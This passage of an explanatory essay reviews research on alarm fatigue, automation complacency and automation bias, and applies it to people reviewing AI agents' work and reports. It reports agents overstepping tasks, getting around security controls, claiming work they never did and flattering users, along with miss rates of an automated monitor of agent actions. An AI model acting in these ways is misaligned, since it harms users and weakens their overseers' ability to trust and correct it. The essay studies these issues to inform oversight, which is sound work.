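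For each potentially critical alarm that sounded while no clinician was in the room, the team measured how long the nurse took to come in or look through a window or door. They also counted how many non-actionable alarms the same patient had set off in the previous two hours. These are the response times their statistical model gave:

| Non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours | Intensive care | General ward |
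|---|---|---|
| 0 to 29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| 30 to 79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

Response times tripled in intensive care and doubled on the ward. Alarm fatigue would produce this pattern, but Bonafide and colleagues acknowledge that the study was too small to rule out other causes. The bottom row is based on only 27 alarms in intensive care and 58 on the ward. A child who sets off 80 alarms in two hours may also differ from one who sets off ten. The nurse may have a heavier workload that day, or may have already been in the room several times and know that the sensor keeps slipping.

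The hospital's researchers repeated the work with 100 patients, 38 nurses and 551 hours of video, enough to account for such differences. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017), a medical news article on the results, reports that 50 of 11,745 alarms were actionable, or one in 235. This time the number of non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours had no effect on response time.

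Response times did vary with other factors. The adjusted median was 10.4 minutes, but nurses reached lethal arrhythmia alarms in 1.2 minutes. They took 5.5 minutes if an earlier alarm from the same patient had needed intervention and 10.7 minutes if none had, a difference that Bonafide and colleagues had suspected in 2015 but had too few cases to test. They were slower when family was in the room, presumably because someone was already watching the child. Nurses in their first year took 4.4 minutes and more experienced nurses took 8.8 minutes, which could reflect fatigue built up over years but could just as easily reflect skill at judging which alarms can wait.

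The hospital's own summary, Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*, reports that nurses answered actionable alarms in under a minute on average. If they had become less responsive to all alarms, the actionable ones would have waited about as long as the rest. Christopher Bonafide, who led the study, took this to mean that the nurses were very good at predicting which alarms would matter. But there were only 50 actionable alarms, so occasional slow responses to dangerous ones might not have appeared in the sample. The summary also reports that nurses got a little slower with each hour of a shift, though it is hard to separate alarm fatigue from ordinary tiredness.

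Swedish emergency departments show a similar split between urgent and minor alarms. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson et al., 2025) covers 396,011 alarms from three of them. Staff confirmed high-severity alarms after a median of 11 seconds and low-severity ones after 132 seconds. The high-severity response slowed by one second for every 128 additional alarms per hour, and the low-severity response slowed by one second for every 4.8. The two busier hospitals averaged 120 alarms an hour. If that rate doubled, these estimates imply an added delay of about one second for serious alarms and 25 seconds for minor ones.

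So staff on these wards respond more slowly mostly to alarms they already consider less important. To do this, they need some way to tell alarms apart before responding, such as the type of alarm or what they know about the patient.

### What false alarms and misses do to people's behaviour

In a 1995 laboratory study, *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton made every alarm identical and controlled how often the alarms were false. Probability matching means answering alarms about as often as they are real. If a quarter of the alarms are real, people answer about a quarter of them.

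When nothing distinguishes one alert from another, this is a poor strategy. With the detector that produced 590 alerts, 95 of them real, someone who answers one in six without knowing which are real makes 98 checks and finds about 16 of the failures. If each check is worth the effort, the person should make all 590, and if it isn't, they should make none. Answering some alerts but not others makes sense only if the person can tell which are more likely to be real, as the nurses seem to have done.

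Joachim Meyer, who studies how people respond to warnings, introduced the distinction between compliance, which is responding when an alert sounds, and reliance, which is trusting that all is well when none does. In Meyer's analysis, a rational person's compliance depends only on how often alerts are real, and their reliance depends only on how often silence is correct. False alarms should therefore reduce compliance, and misses should reduce reliance. If a detector often gives false alarms but never misses a real problem, people should be slow to answer its alerts and relaxed when it is quiet.

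Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested this with 32 students in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006). Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting ball on target while watching a hard-to-read gauge, and had to press a key if the gauge left its safe range. One group had no help. A second had an alarm that was always right. A third had an alarm that never missed a failure but gave 32 false alarms alongside 40 correct ones. The fourth had an alarm that gave no false alarms but missed 32 of 40 failures. The researchers told the students in advance which kind of mistake to expect.

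Misses affected students as Meyer's analysis predicts. When the miss-prone alarm sounded, students responded in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as with the perfect alarm (0.41). When it stayed silent during a real failure, they almost never assumed that all was well, because they were checking the gauge themselves.

False alarms did more damage. When the alarm sounded for a real failure, students with the false-alarm-prone system took 1.69 seconds to respond, about four times as long as students with the perfect alarm. They still responded to 93% of these alarms, so they had not stopped listening, and Dixon and colleagues think they were double-checking the gauge first. While the alarm was quiet, they also steered the ball worse than students with no alarm at all. They kept looking at the gauge, although they could safely have ignored it until the alarm sounded, because the alarm had never missed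 a failure.

Across all trials with a failure, the false-alarm group averaged 1.91 seconds, compared with 0.82 for the group without an alarm. People did worse with this alarm than with none, even though 56% of its alerts were real. In the invoice run, one in six of the detector's alerts was real.

One explanation is that people notice false alarms more than misses. A false alarm is obvious and annoying, while a miss may go unnoticed, so false alarms may lower trust in the whole system. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, tried to remove that difference by giving feedback after each answer, so that both kinds of error were equally visible. Their 60 students looked for the digit 3 in blurred images, with a red or green cue before each image. In two of the groups, green cues, which meant "no threat", were right 90% of the time. Students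 relied on the green cues in the group where red cues were right 95% of the time, but the researchers found no sign of this in the group where red cues were right only 75% of the time.

However, making green cues more or less accurate had no effect on how students responded to red ones. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may fear missing something more than checking needlessly, so any doubt about the system makes them reluctant to relax. Both experiments used students and simple displays, and the first had only eight people in each group, but in both, false alarms reduced the benefit people got from silence.

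A cluttered failure report could then make the bookkeeper slower to act on the two real timeouts in a list of 12. It could also make them lose confidence in the 177 invoices that the agent reported as matching, and start rechecking those. Rechecking, the opposite of complacency, wastes time, but it might also catch some of the failures the report left out.

### Air traffic controllers

Christopher Wickens, one of the researchers on the joystick experiment, also looked for the cry-wolf effect in real control rooms. A conflict alert warns an air traffic controller that two aircraft may soon come closer than the rules allow. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) used radar records surrounding 497 of these alerts at five facilities to determine whether each alert was true, whether an aircraft changed course in response and how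 long that took.

Overall, 47% of the alerts were false, and some facilities had more false alerts than others. There appeared to be no cry-wolf effect, since controllers at facilities with more false alerts did not ignore more true ones or respond more slowly, and their aircraft did not lose the required separation more often.

The share of false alerts cannot explain why the controllers behaved differently from the students, because it was almost the same in the joystick experiment, at 44%. The difference in tasks is a more likely explanation. Students had to work out from an awkward gauge whether something was wrong, and their second task suffered whenever they looked. Controllers watch the aircraft as their main job, and Wickens and colleagues found that they often acted before the alert sounded. An alert, true or false, has little influence on someone who already knows about the situation.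 In *Human factors analysis of safety alerts in air traffic control*, a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2007) also found that most alerts got no response and that controllers who did act had mostly done so before the alert.

There are weaker explanations as well. Comparing false-alert rates across only five facilities would reveal a large effect but could easily miss a modest one. The students' delay was just over a second, which would hardly show in an airliner's track. And we can't assume that a finding from alerts that were right about half the time holds for alerts that are nearly always wrong. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) covers one such system, in western Africa, which raised 315 conflict alerts in 11 months, 313 of which experts judged false.

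In one way, the bookkeeper is worse off than the controllers. Controllers see the aircraft on a screen all day, but the bookkeeper was doing something else while the agent worked and first learns of a timeout from the report. Knowing the suppliers may make up for some of this. A bookkeeper who knows that one supplier's orders are always in the database and that another's often arrive late can guess which missing order to call about, much as a nurse can guess which child needs a visit.

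### Permission prompts in an AI agent

The most direct evidence about agents comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software. In manual mode, it asks the user for permission before running a command or changing a file. In auto mode, a second model reviews the proposed actions and blocks those that look dangerous or go beyond what the user asked for.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts and describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August 2026, users were approving 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

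That figure alone does not show fatigue. Most of the commands are probably harmless, as Anthropic acknowledges. If 97% of them were harmless, a perfectly attentive user would also approve 97%.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they don't simply agree to whatever the agent puts in front of them. But plans differ from prompts in several ways. A developer may see hundreds of prompts in a day and far fewer plans, and may reject a safe plan because they want the work done differently. The rejection rate shows that users read plans closely enough to disagree with them, but not that they would find a single bad step in a long plan, which Friedrichsen worried they would miss.

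Many users have also turned off some or all of the prompts. According to Anthropic, 62% have used a mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions start with the checks off. This resembles a nurse silencing a monitor, though a user may have reasonably decided that nothing on a test machine needs protecting.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to find out whether people were reading the prompts. The testers did coding work in an environment built for the study, knowing that they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, a single prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the researchers recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

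Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, stopped the command. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%, including 800 that testers had approved. Together, the testers and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands, six more than auto mode alone. Those six were about 5% of the 116 commands auto mode missed, well below the testers' overall rate of 13.6%, which suggests that the commands auto mode missed were also hard for people to catch.

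Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed about the same.

The fall from 17% to 5% is large and fits alarm fatigue well, but the testers may also have been tired after a long session, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers from the start. Anthropic does not report whether it randomized when in a session the dangerous command appeared.

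More important, about five in six testers approved the dangerous command even early on, so fatigue from the session can't explain much of that. They may have already had the habit from years of clicking through similar prompts. Or they may have seen no reason to read carefully, since the project wasn't theirs and a mistake wouldn't have affected them.

A nurse could often judge an alarm's importance from the patient or the type of alarm before going to the room. The testers had all the information they needed in the text of the command, but they had to read it to find out that this prompt was different, because at a glance it looked the same as the previous 50.

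Anthropic also studied real work, which partly answers the objection about test projects. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, and used a model to grade how much harm the agent had done and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. But users chose their own mode, and those who keep manual approval may do riskier work. Because all the sessions had been flagged, neither percentage is a rate for ordinary use.

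Anthropic makes auto mode, designed the comparison, and judged which commands were clearly dangerous. It published these results in the announcement that auto mode was becoming the default for most subscribers. Anthropic was more cautious in an earlier account, which reported that the automated check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. For someone who reviews every action carefully, it called the switch to auto mode "arguably a regression".

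The arithmetic of rare failures also applies to the automated check, which works in two stages. Anthropic tested both on 10,000 ordinary actions by its own staff's agents. The quick first stage wrongly blocked 8.5% of these and missed 6.6% of the 52 real cases of overstepping. Adding a slower second stage cut the wrong blocks to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%. If one action in 1,000 really oversteps, about one block in 90 would be justified with the first stage alone, and about one in six with both. The developers accepted more misses so that a larger share of alerts would be justified, and the joystick experiment suggests that this can be a good trade when a person has to respond.

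It is less clear how much of this applies to failure reports, because a permission prompt is an odd kind of alert. It appears because an action belongs to a certain category, whether or not anything has gone wrong. It interrupts the user, and the quickest way to get back to work is to approve the action. A line in a failure report describes something that has already failed, if the agent is honest, and acting on it takes more than a click. The report also arrives once per task, like a plan, so users may read it as attentively as they read plans. But if it contains 40 lines about timeouts and retries, users may give each line only as much attention as they give a prompt.

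### An experiment on failure reports

None of these studies gave people a failure report, so they can't settle how readers of such reports behave. A fairly simple experiment could.

Researchers could recruit working bookkeepers and have each review 20 reports from an invoice agent over four weeks. Half would get short reports that list only problems needing action. The other half would get the same reports with 15 extra harmless notices, such as a lookup that timed out once and then worked. One of each person's reports would also contain a serious problem, such as a $2,000 payment that the agent may have sent twice. The researchers would record whether the bookkeeper checks the payment before approving the run.

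The timing of the serious problem matters most. It should appear in the first report for a randomly chosen half of each group, and in the twentieth for the rest. If readers of the long reports miss it in the first report, the cause is clutter, not fatigue. If they find it in the first report but miss it in the twentieth, they have learned to stop reading. The readers of short reports provide the comparison, since they may also get bored by the fourth week.

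Shortly before the last report, some participants could also learn that the agent now handles payments ten times as large. If they had been skimming only to save effort, they should start reading carefully again.

The researchers should also count the invoices each person opens that the agent did not flag. Readers of the cluttered reports will open more of these invoices if the laboratory findings on reliance hold, and fewer if clutter simply makes people disengage.

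If 60% of people find the duplicate payment in one group and 45% in another, a study with about 170 people per group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The four main groups would need nearly 700 people in total, fewer than Anthropic hired, and the variation with larger payments would add to that. It would be harder to make sure the bookkeepers have something to lose. Paying them for each problem they catch would help, and so would running the study on their own firm's accounts, with the employer's consent and someone standing by to stop any payment that is actually wrong.

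## Do people notice failures that nothing announces?

People miss many unannounced failures, often while they believe they are checking carefully. The officers of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* missed one this way for about 34 hours in June 1995. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the voyage in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

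### A ship 17 miles off course

The ship left Bermuda for Boston at noon on 9 June with 1,509 people aboard. Its autopilot steered by position data from a satellite navigation (GPS) receiver. Within about an hour, the antenna cable pulled away from its connector, and the receiver switched to dead reckoning, as designed. Dead reckoning estimates a ship's position from a known starting point and the ship's heading and speed. It does not account for wind and current, so the autopilot no longer corrected for them. The ship drifted west-southwest at about half a nautical mile an hour. At 10:25 the next evening it ran aground on a shoal near Nantucket Island, 17 nautical miles from where the officers thought it was. The grounding injured nobody, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

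The failure did produce some signals, and other equipment on the bridge could have exposed it:

| What could have alerted the officers | Why it did not |
|---|---|
| The receiver chirped for one second, like a wristwatch alarm | It was in the chart room behind the main console, probably out of earshot |
| The receiver's small screen showed "SOL" (no satellite solution) and "DR" (dead reckoning) for the rest of the voyage | The officers read coordinates off the same screen and overlooked the letters, although they knew what they meant |
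| The receiver marked its data as invalid | The autopilot's maker had not programmed it to read that marker |
| The receiver had a switch for a loud external alarm | The installer did not connect an alarm to it |
| The autopilot sounded an alarm if its own position estimate and the receiver's differed by more than 200 metres | Both estimates now came from the same compass and speed readings, so they agreed |
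| A depth alarm normally sounded when there was less than three metres of water under the ship | It was still at zero, the setting for harbours |
| A second navigation receiver, which used radio stations on land, was working | The officers treated it as a spare and did not compare the two carefully |

The officers had learned to overlook the letters on the screen. When the receiver had lost its satellites before, the map on the radar display had usually jumped about and the autopilot's loud position alarm had gone off. So the officers came to depend on that alarm, which should have been the backup. When it did not sound on this voyage, they probably assumed the GPS was working. The NTSB calls this "primary/backup inversion", a term from research on cockpits.

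Raytheon's receiver marked estimated positions as invalid, but STN Atlas, which made the autopilot, assumed that a receiver without a satellite signal would send blank fields or a position that never changed. An agent's developer makes the same kind of mistake by expecting an error flag from a tool that returns "ok" and an empty record.

The officers checked the ship's position every hour by plotting it on a chart, as the captain required. But they took the coordinates from the GPS receiver, so the chart agreed with the autopilot's map however far the ship had drifted. A bookkeeper does something similar when comparing the total in an agent's message with a spreadsheet that the same agent wrote.

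On the second evening, the crew began to get evidence from outside the navigation system. At about 6:45 the chief officer saw a radar target when and where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. Glare from the setting sun kept him from confirming it by eye. The NTSB thinks the target was probably a different buoy, which marked a wreck about 17 miles west of the lanes, and that the match was a coincidence.

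The second officer took over at 8:00. Lookouts reported a yellow light and then several high red lights, which were on Nantucket. The officer never saw the next buoy in the lanes, but he told the captain he had, because the GPS showed the ship on track and "perhaps the radar did not reflect the buoy". He acknowledged each lookout report but took no action, including on one shortly before the grounding of blue and white water dead ahead.

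Each of these signs had an innocent explanation, and the map on the console still showed the ship within 200 metres of its planned track. The NTSB concludes that the officers were in effect "sailing the map display".

Hindsight makes the clues look clearer than they were, and investigators study the voyages that end badly. These officers also had little preparation. Their company had not bought the manufacturer's training, and the second officer stood watch alone after three weeks of learning on the job. Still, it is hard to blame the accident on a lack of checking, because the officers checked every hour, though always against the instrument that had failed.

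### Steady machines and busy people

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, measured how well people catch an automated system's failures while doing other tasks. In four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation on a personal computer, 40 participants did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine watched for system malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which the participants were supposed to catch. For some participants, the routine caught the same share of malfunctions throughout, either high or low. For others, the share switched between high and low every ten minutes.

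After about 20 minutes, people whose routine had constant reliability caught substantially fewer of the malfunctions it missed than people whose routine varied in reliability. Some of the constant routines were good and some were poor, so constancy seems to have mattered, not just high reliability. When watching for malfunctions was their only task, people caught the misses very efficiently, whatever the routine's reliability.

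The single-task result suggests that people could see the failures but missed them when other tasks competed for their attention. Every glance at the monitoring display took time from the tracking and fuel tasks, and a glance at a steady system mostly confirmed what they already expected. People with the variable routine kept running into periods of poor performance, which gave them a reason to keep looking. The others' missed failures don't by themselves show that they looked too seldom, since Moray and Inagaki's ideal monitor would also miss some.

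The loss of attention seems to be reversible. In an experiment by Parasuraman and Mouloua (1996), all groups caught few automation failures during their first 40 minutes. Two groups then did the job by hand for ten minutes and caught significantly more failures once the automation resumed. Ten more minutes of work should not have helped if tiredness alone had caused the earlier misses, although the change of task may have refreshed people. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, however, found complacency in experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not remove it.

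In both experiments the automation failed in separate, identifiable events. An agent can also get slightly worse overall, for example after an update to its model or one of its tools. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, analysed how 60 people responded to this kind of decline. The participants inspected phone screens for scratches with the help of an automated aid. In each scenario they first learned how accurate the aid was, either 75% or 90%. They then checked its answers for another 100 trials and pressed a button if they thought it had become less accurate. Its accuracy fell by five percentage points, ten points or not at all, and nothing announced any change.

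By the end of the 100 trials, an aid that started at 75% accuracy had to lose about 2.5 percentage points before a participant had a 50% chance of having reported a decline. An aid that started at 90% had to lose about 4.6. This is odd, because the same decline should be easier to see in the better aid. Losing five points increases a 90% aid's errors by half, but a 75% aid's errors by only a fifth.

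False reports explain much of the difference. When the aid had not declined, the statistical model implies that a typical participant had a 31% chance of wrongly reporting a decline with the 75% aid and a 9% chance with the 90% aid. So people were at least as good at spotting a decline in the better aid, but more reluctant to report one. Tan and colleagues suggest that a good start leads people to attribute early errors to chance. Their participants also knew to watch for a decline, whereas a bookkeeper using a familiar agent usually has no particular reason to.

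### Why the first failure is the hardest to catch

Wickens calls a failure a "black swan" when it is so rare that the user thinks it can't happen, or at least not to them. If an agent fails badly in one run out of 1,000, a user who has given it 100 tasks has about a 90% chance of never having seen a bad failure.

That user has had no reason to look for the failure and does not know what it looks like. They also have 100 good runs that make it easy to dismiss an odd detail. The GPS on the *Royal Majesty* had served its officers for three and a half years, and the NTSB thinks this may have convinced them they didn't need a second source.

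A record may also look clean partly because some failures went unnoticed. Suppose one run in 20 hides a gap, and the bookkeeper would notice one gap in three. After 20 runs, there is about a 36% chance that no gap has occurred, but about a 71% chance that the bookkeeper has noticed none. The first gap the bookkeeper notices may be the third that occurred. The bookkeeper remembers each unnoticed gap as a good run, which makes the next one a little harder to believe.

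### Does more automation make failures worse?

Wickens defines the degree of automation by which stages of a task the automation handles and how much of each it does alone. The stages are filtering information, working out what is going on, choosing what to do, and doing it. At each stage, the automation can leave more or less to the person. For example, it can suggest several actions, suggest one, or act unless the person objects. Wickens claims, in the phrase "The higher the tree, the harder it falls," that a higher degree of automation helps people more when it works and hurts them more when it fails.

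The main evidence is a meta-analysis by Onnasch, Wickens, Manzey and Li, which pools the results of earlier experiments. As automation did more, people performed better in routine operation and worse after a failure. They also understood the situation less well, even while everything was working. Wickens gives two explanations for the worse performance after a failure. People stop looking at the process, so they don't notice the failure. If they do notice, they don't understand what the automation was doing, so they step in wrongly, too late or not at all.

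In the invoice example, a tool that lists possible mismatches and leaves the bookkeeper to judge each one would have a low degree of automation. An agent that matches the invoices, corrects the ledger and pays the suppliers would be close to the highest degree. If Wickens is right, switching from the tool to the agent saves time in most weeks but makes the outcome worse in a week when the automation fails.

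Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning dispute that the pattern holds in realistic work. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), they looked for it among licensed operators in a nuclear control-room simulator and did not find it.

A control room might differ from a laboratory because its operators have trained for years on the same plant, work in crews with written procedures, and have many displays that do not depend on the automation. Participants in laboratory experiments have often learned the task that day. But simulator studies with professional crews tend to be small, and a small study can miss a moderate effect.

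The bookkeeper has something in common with both groups. They may know the accounts as well as an operator knows the plant, but they work alone, have no training in how the agent fails, and read mostly the agent's own text about the run. Until someone tests the claim on agents, the laboratory result looks like the safer guess. A direct test would give the same people one agent that proposes changes and another that makes them, and compare how well they cope when each goes wrong.

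### Programmers checking an agent's code

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people notice an AI agent's unannounced mistakes. The 36 participants, aged 19 to 35, could all program in Python at a basic level or better. Each completed six short tasks in which a coding agent wrote one function, such as one that calculates what each club member owes.

The agent's code was correct in two of the six tasks, had a silent defect in two, and failed visibly in two. Each task had automatic checks that the code had to pass before the participant could hand it in. Code with a silent defect passed these checks, while code with a visible failure did not and had a comment explaining what was wrong. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and ask the agent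 questions.

The billing task had a silent defect: the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the provided example would not necessarily reveal this, but a participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would get a balance above zero and know something was wrong.

Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable data, or 39%. The rate varied widely by defect. Nine of 12 people fixed the billing defect, but only one of 12 fixed a defect in the timetable task that merged two classes if one began when the other ended. The overall rate therefore depends as much on the choice of defects as on the people.

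More skilled programmers also fixed more of the silent defects. Advanced programmers fixed 57%, intermediate ones 39% and beginners 17%, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, so using agents regularly had apparently not taught people how to check the agents' work.

After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that their solution met all the requirements. In 34 of the 43 cases where the defect survived (79%), they gave a 4 or a 5. Their average confidence was almost as high when they had missed the defect as when they had fixed it. So asking users whether they are satisfied with an agent's work would reveal very little about whether the work is sound.

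A second rating, of how thoroughly people had checked, was a little more useful. The sixteen people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves, on average, 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed. But people used the scale differently, so a 4 from one person did not indicate more checking than a 3 from another.

Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Repairing a defect takes time, as does finding it, so this difference doesn't show that five more minutes would have helped on the other tasks. Participants also spent longer on the timetable task, which almost everyone got wrong (8.7 minutes), than on the billing task, which most got right (6.1 minutes).

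The most useful part of the study is its account of where the checking broke down. Dissanayake and colleagues went through the messages, test runs and edits in all 71 cases:

| How far the participant got | Cases |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Checked further, but only in a general way, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to "check" the code | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
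| Produced a result that exposed the defect, but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect, but did not manage to fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect after a well-aimed check | 26 |
| Fixed the defect in another way | 2 |

In 65 of the 71 cases, people went beyond the required checks, just as the ship's officers went on plotting positions. But in 29 of the 43 failed cases, they never tested anything specific to the task. One participant reported running the tests and the required check, then assuming the solution was correct when both passed. Another noticed that the supplied example did not test one of the requirements, tested that requirement separately, and caught a defect.

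In five cases, people had the evidence on screen and did not recognise it, like the officers who read coordinates next to the letters "DR". But these were a small share of the total. Most failures happened earlier, because people did not think of the question that would have exposed the defect.

Users who are bad at finding failures also have more reason to skip the search, and then they get no practice at it. In the earlier example, a five-minute search of the log was worthwhile if more than one run in 60 hid a gap, assuming the search found 90% of gaps. If it found only 39%, the threshold would rise to one run in 26. The bookkeeper's search is probably easier than the programmers', though, because a timeout appears in the log as an error, while a reader has to work out that a rule about refunds is wrong.

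### Does a visible failure make people more careful?

Halfway through, the researchers showed participants how their first three solutions had done. In the second half, people fixed 51% of the silent defects, up from 28%. They were no more likely to go beyond the required checks, but those who did were more likely to recognise the defect. Their confidence hardly changed. Some of this improvement may be specific to the experimental setting. After failing a task that had seemed fine, one participant decided there might be "a trap in the questions" and checked the rest more thoroughly.

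Visible failures within the run of tasks had a more puzzling effect. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came directly after a visible failure, but only one of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that the visible failure made people alert and that a single success reassured them. Users they had interviewed beforehand described the same thing. One recalled that an AI system had cited an article that did not exist, and that this "snapped me out of it".

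The second group had only six people, and the researchers call the result suggestive. The drop to 9% is also larger than fading alertness would explain, since that should only have returned people to the usual rate of about 39%. Six people who happened to be weaker programmers could have produced a figure that low. Overall, participants fixed about two in five silent defects whether or not a visible failure had come first. A brief rise in attention after a failure is plausible and would fit the finding that people keep watching automation whose reliability varies, but this experiment can't show how long it lasts.

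The 39% may also be too high or too low for ordinary use. Two-thirds of the tasks contained faulty code, far more than the user of a good agent would see, so participants had more reason to be suspicious than most users do. A user with months of clean runs may do worse. But the tasks were short, participants weren't working on their own code, and one said they would have checked more serious work more carefully. People may therefore be better at finding mistakes in work that affects them.

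### The failures that users expect to miss

Mittal and colleagues collected 23 kinds of agent failure from Reddit and asked 73 users to rate them. Each user read scenarios for five kinds and scored how serious each one was and how easy it would be to notice. The more serious a failure seemed, the harder people expected it to be to notice. Across the 23 kinds, the two ratings had a fairly strong correlation of −0.61.

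People rated an agent getting around a security control as the most serious failure, with an average of 4.24 out of 5. Other failures they rated as both serious and hard to notice were taking a major step without asking and reporting work the agent never did. One Reddit user found out only later that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged after reporting that it had changed it.

People may have rated some failures as serious because they are hidden, so the correlation does not prove that agents hide their worst mistakes. It does suggest a problem with asking users how often agents fail, because people can only report the failures they notice. More people said they had experienced the kinds of failure that were rated as easy to notice. Thirteen of 16 people said they had met an agent that flattered them too much, but only five of 17 said they had met one that got around a security control.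 Getting around a security control is probably rarer, but a survey would make it look rarer than it is.

People who had experienced a kind of failure rated it about half a point easier to notice than people who only thought it plausible. This could be because the first failure is the hardest to catch, or because the people who notice such failures easily are the ones who know they have experienced them.

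Some users had changed how they check their agents' work. One participant, whose agent had gone beyond the task, now reads a comparison of the files from before and after each run "rather than trusting the agent's summary". That comparison comes from the files themselves, so it is an independent source, like those the *Royal Majesty*'s officers had on the bridge and did not use.

### What longer and more natural tasks would add

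Dissanayake and colleagues want future studies to use failures that occur naturally in larger projects, and to follow people as they get used to an agent. Parasuraman and colleagues saw detection fall after about 20 minutes with steady automation, but a bookkeeper may use the same agent every week for a year. Longer studies could show whether detection levels off after the first few weeks or keeps falling, which the short experiments can't.

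A longer study would also record when people find a failure. In the programming experiment, a defect counted as missed if it was still in the code when the participant handed it in. At work, the bookkeeper might find an unchecked invoice the next morning and lose a few minutes, or find it three months later when a supplier complains, which might cost a good deal of money. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* found their failure only after the ship had hit the shoal.

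To learn how long a visible failure keeps people alert, researchers would need to vary the number of clean runs that follow it, from none to perhaps 20. If users caught 50% of silent failures right after a visible one and 39% after a few clean runs, a study that tested each person once would need about 320 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

The hardest part of studying this would be knowing which runs had failed. When a tool returns an error, the software that runs the agent can record it, and researchers can compare that record with what the user noticed. But nothing records that an agent wrongly used last month's file instead of waiting for the live database. To find failures like that, someone who knows the work would have to redo a random sample of runs by hand, including runs everybody was happy with.

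## Does a confident report replace people's own checking?

People often act on a machine's wrong advice even when the evidence against it is on their screen. Students, airline pilots and experienced radiologists all do this, and warning them that the machine makes mistakes helps only a little. But all of this evidence concerns advice, such as a diagnosis or an instruction to press a button. A bookkeeper who reads "I checked all 200 invoices against their purchase orders" has to judge a claim about finished work, which may be harder.

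### Students and pilots with an imperfect aid

Researchers give people an aid that sometimes fails, alongside instruments that never do, and count two kinds of error. People make an omission error when they don't act because the aid was silent, and a commission error when they follow its wrong advice despite other evidence.

*Automation*, Linda Skitka's report to NASA, describes a classic experiment that she, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 1999. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, and pressed a button whenever a gauge went into its red zone or their aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers told this group that the aid could miss events or give faulty instructions, but that the gauges and the map were always right.

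Of the 100 events in a session, the aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. These are the average numbers of correct responses:

| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 where the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 where the aid was silent | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 where the aid gave a wrong instruction | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Those with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

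Even so, the aid improved the students' performance overall. It added about 13 correct responses per 100 events it got right and removed about 52 per 100 it got wrong. If students had treated a worse aid the same way, it would have stopped helping once it was wrong about one time in five. This calculation treats every error as equally serious, which is reasonable in a simulator, but a single duplicate invoice payment can cost more than the agent saves in a week.

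The students followed the aid even though they didn't think it was infallible. On average they put its accuracy at about 82%, when it was actually 94%. Those who agreed more strongly that it let them off-load responsibility tended to make more omission errors (correlation 0.44) and commission errors (correlation 0.66). But they answered that question after the task, so they may have been describing what they had just done.

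*Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) tested professional pilots of highly automated aircraft on simulated flights. Beforehand, the researchers reminded them that an engine fire has five other indicators besides a message on the warning display. During the flight, the display falsely reported a fire. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), virtually all the pilots shut down the engine. In a questionnaire afterwards, they said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

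On reflection, the pilots thought they should not have shut down the engine, though one could defend the decision because an airliner can fly without one of its engines and a real fire is extremely dangerous. They knew the rule and didn't apply it, so a bookkeeper's sincere intention to spot-check an agent's reports is weak evidence that the checks will happen.

### Why a warning is not enough

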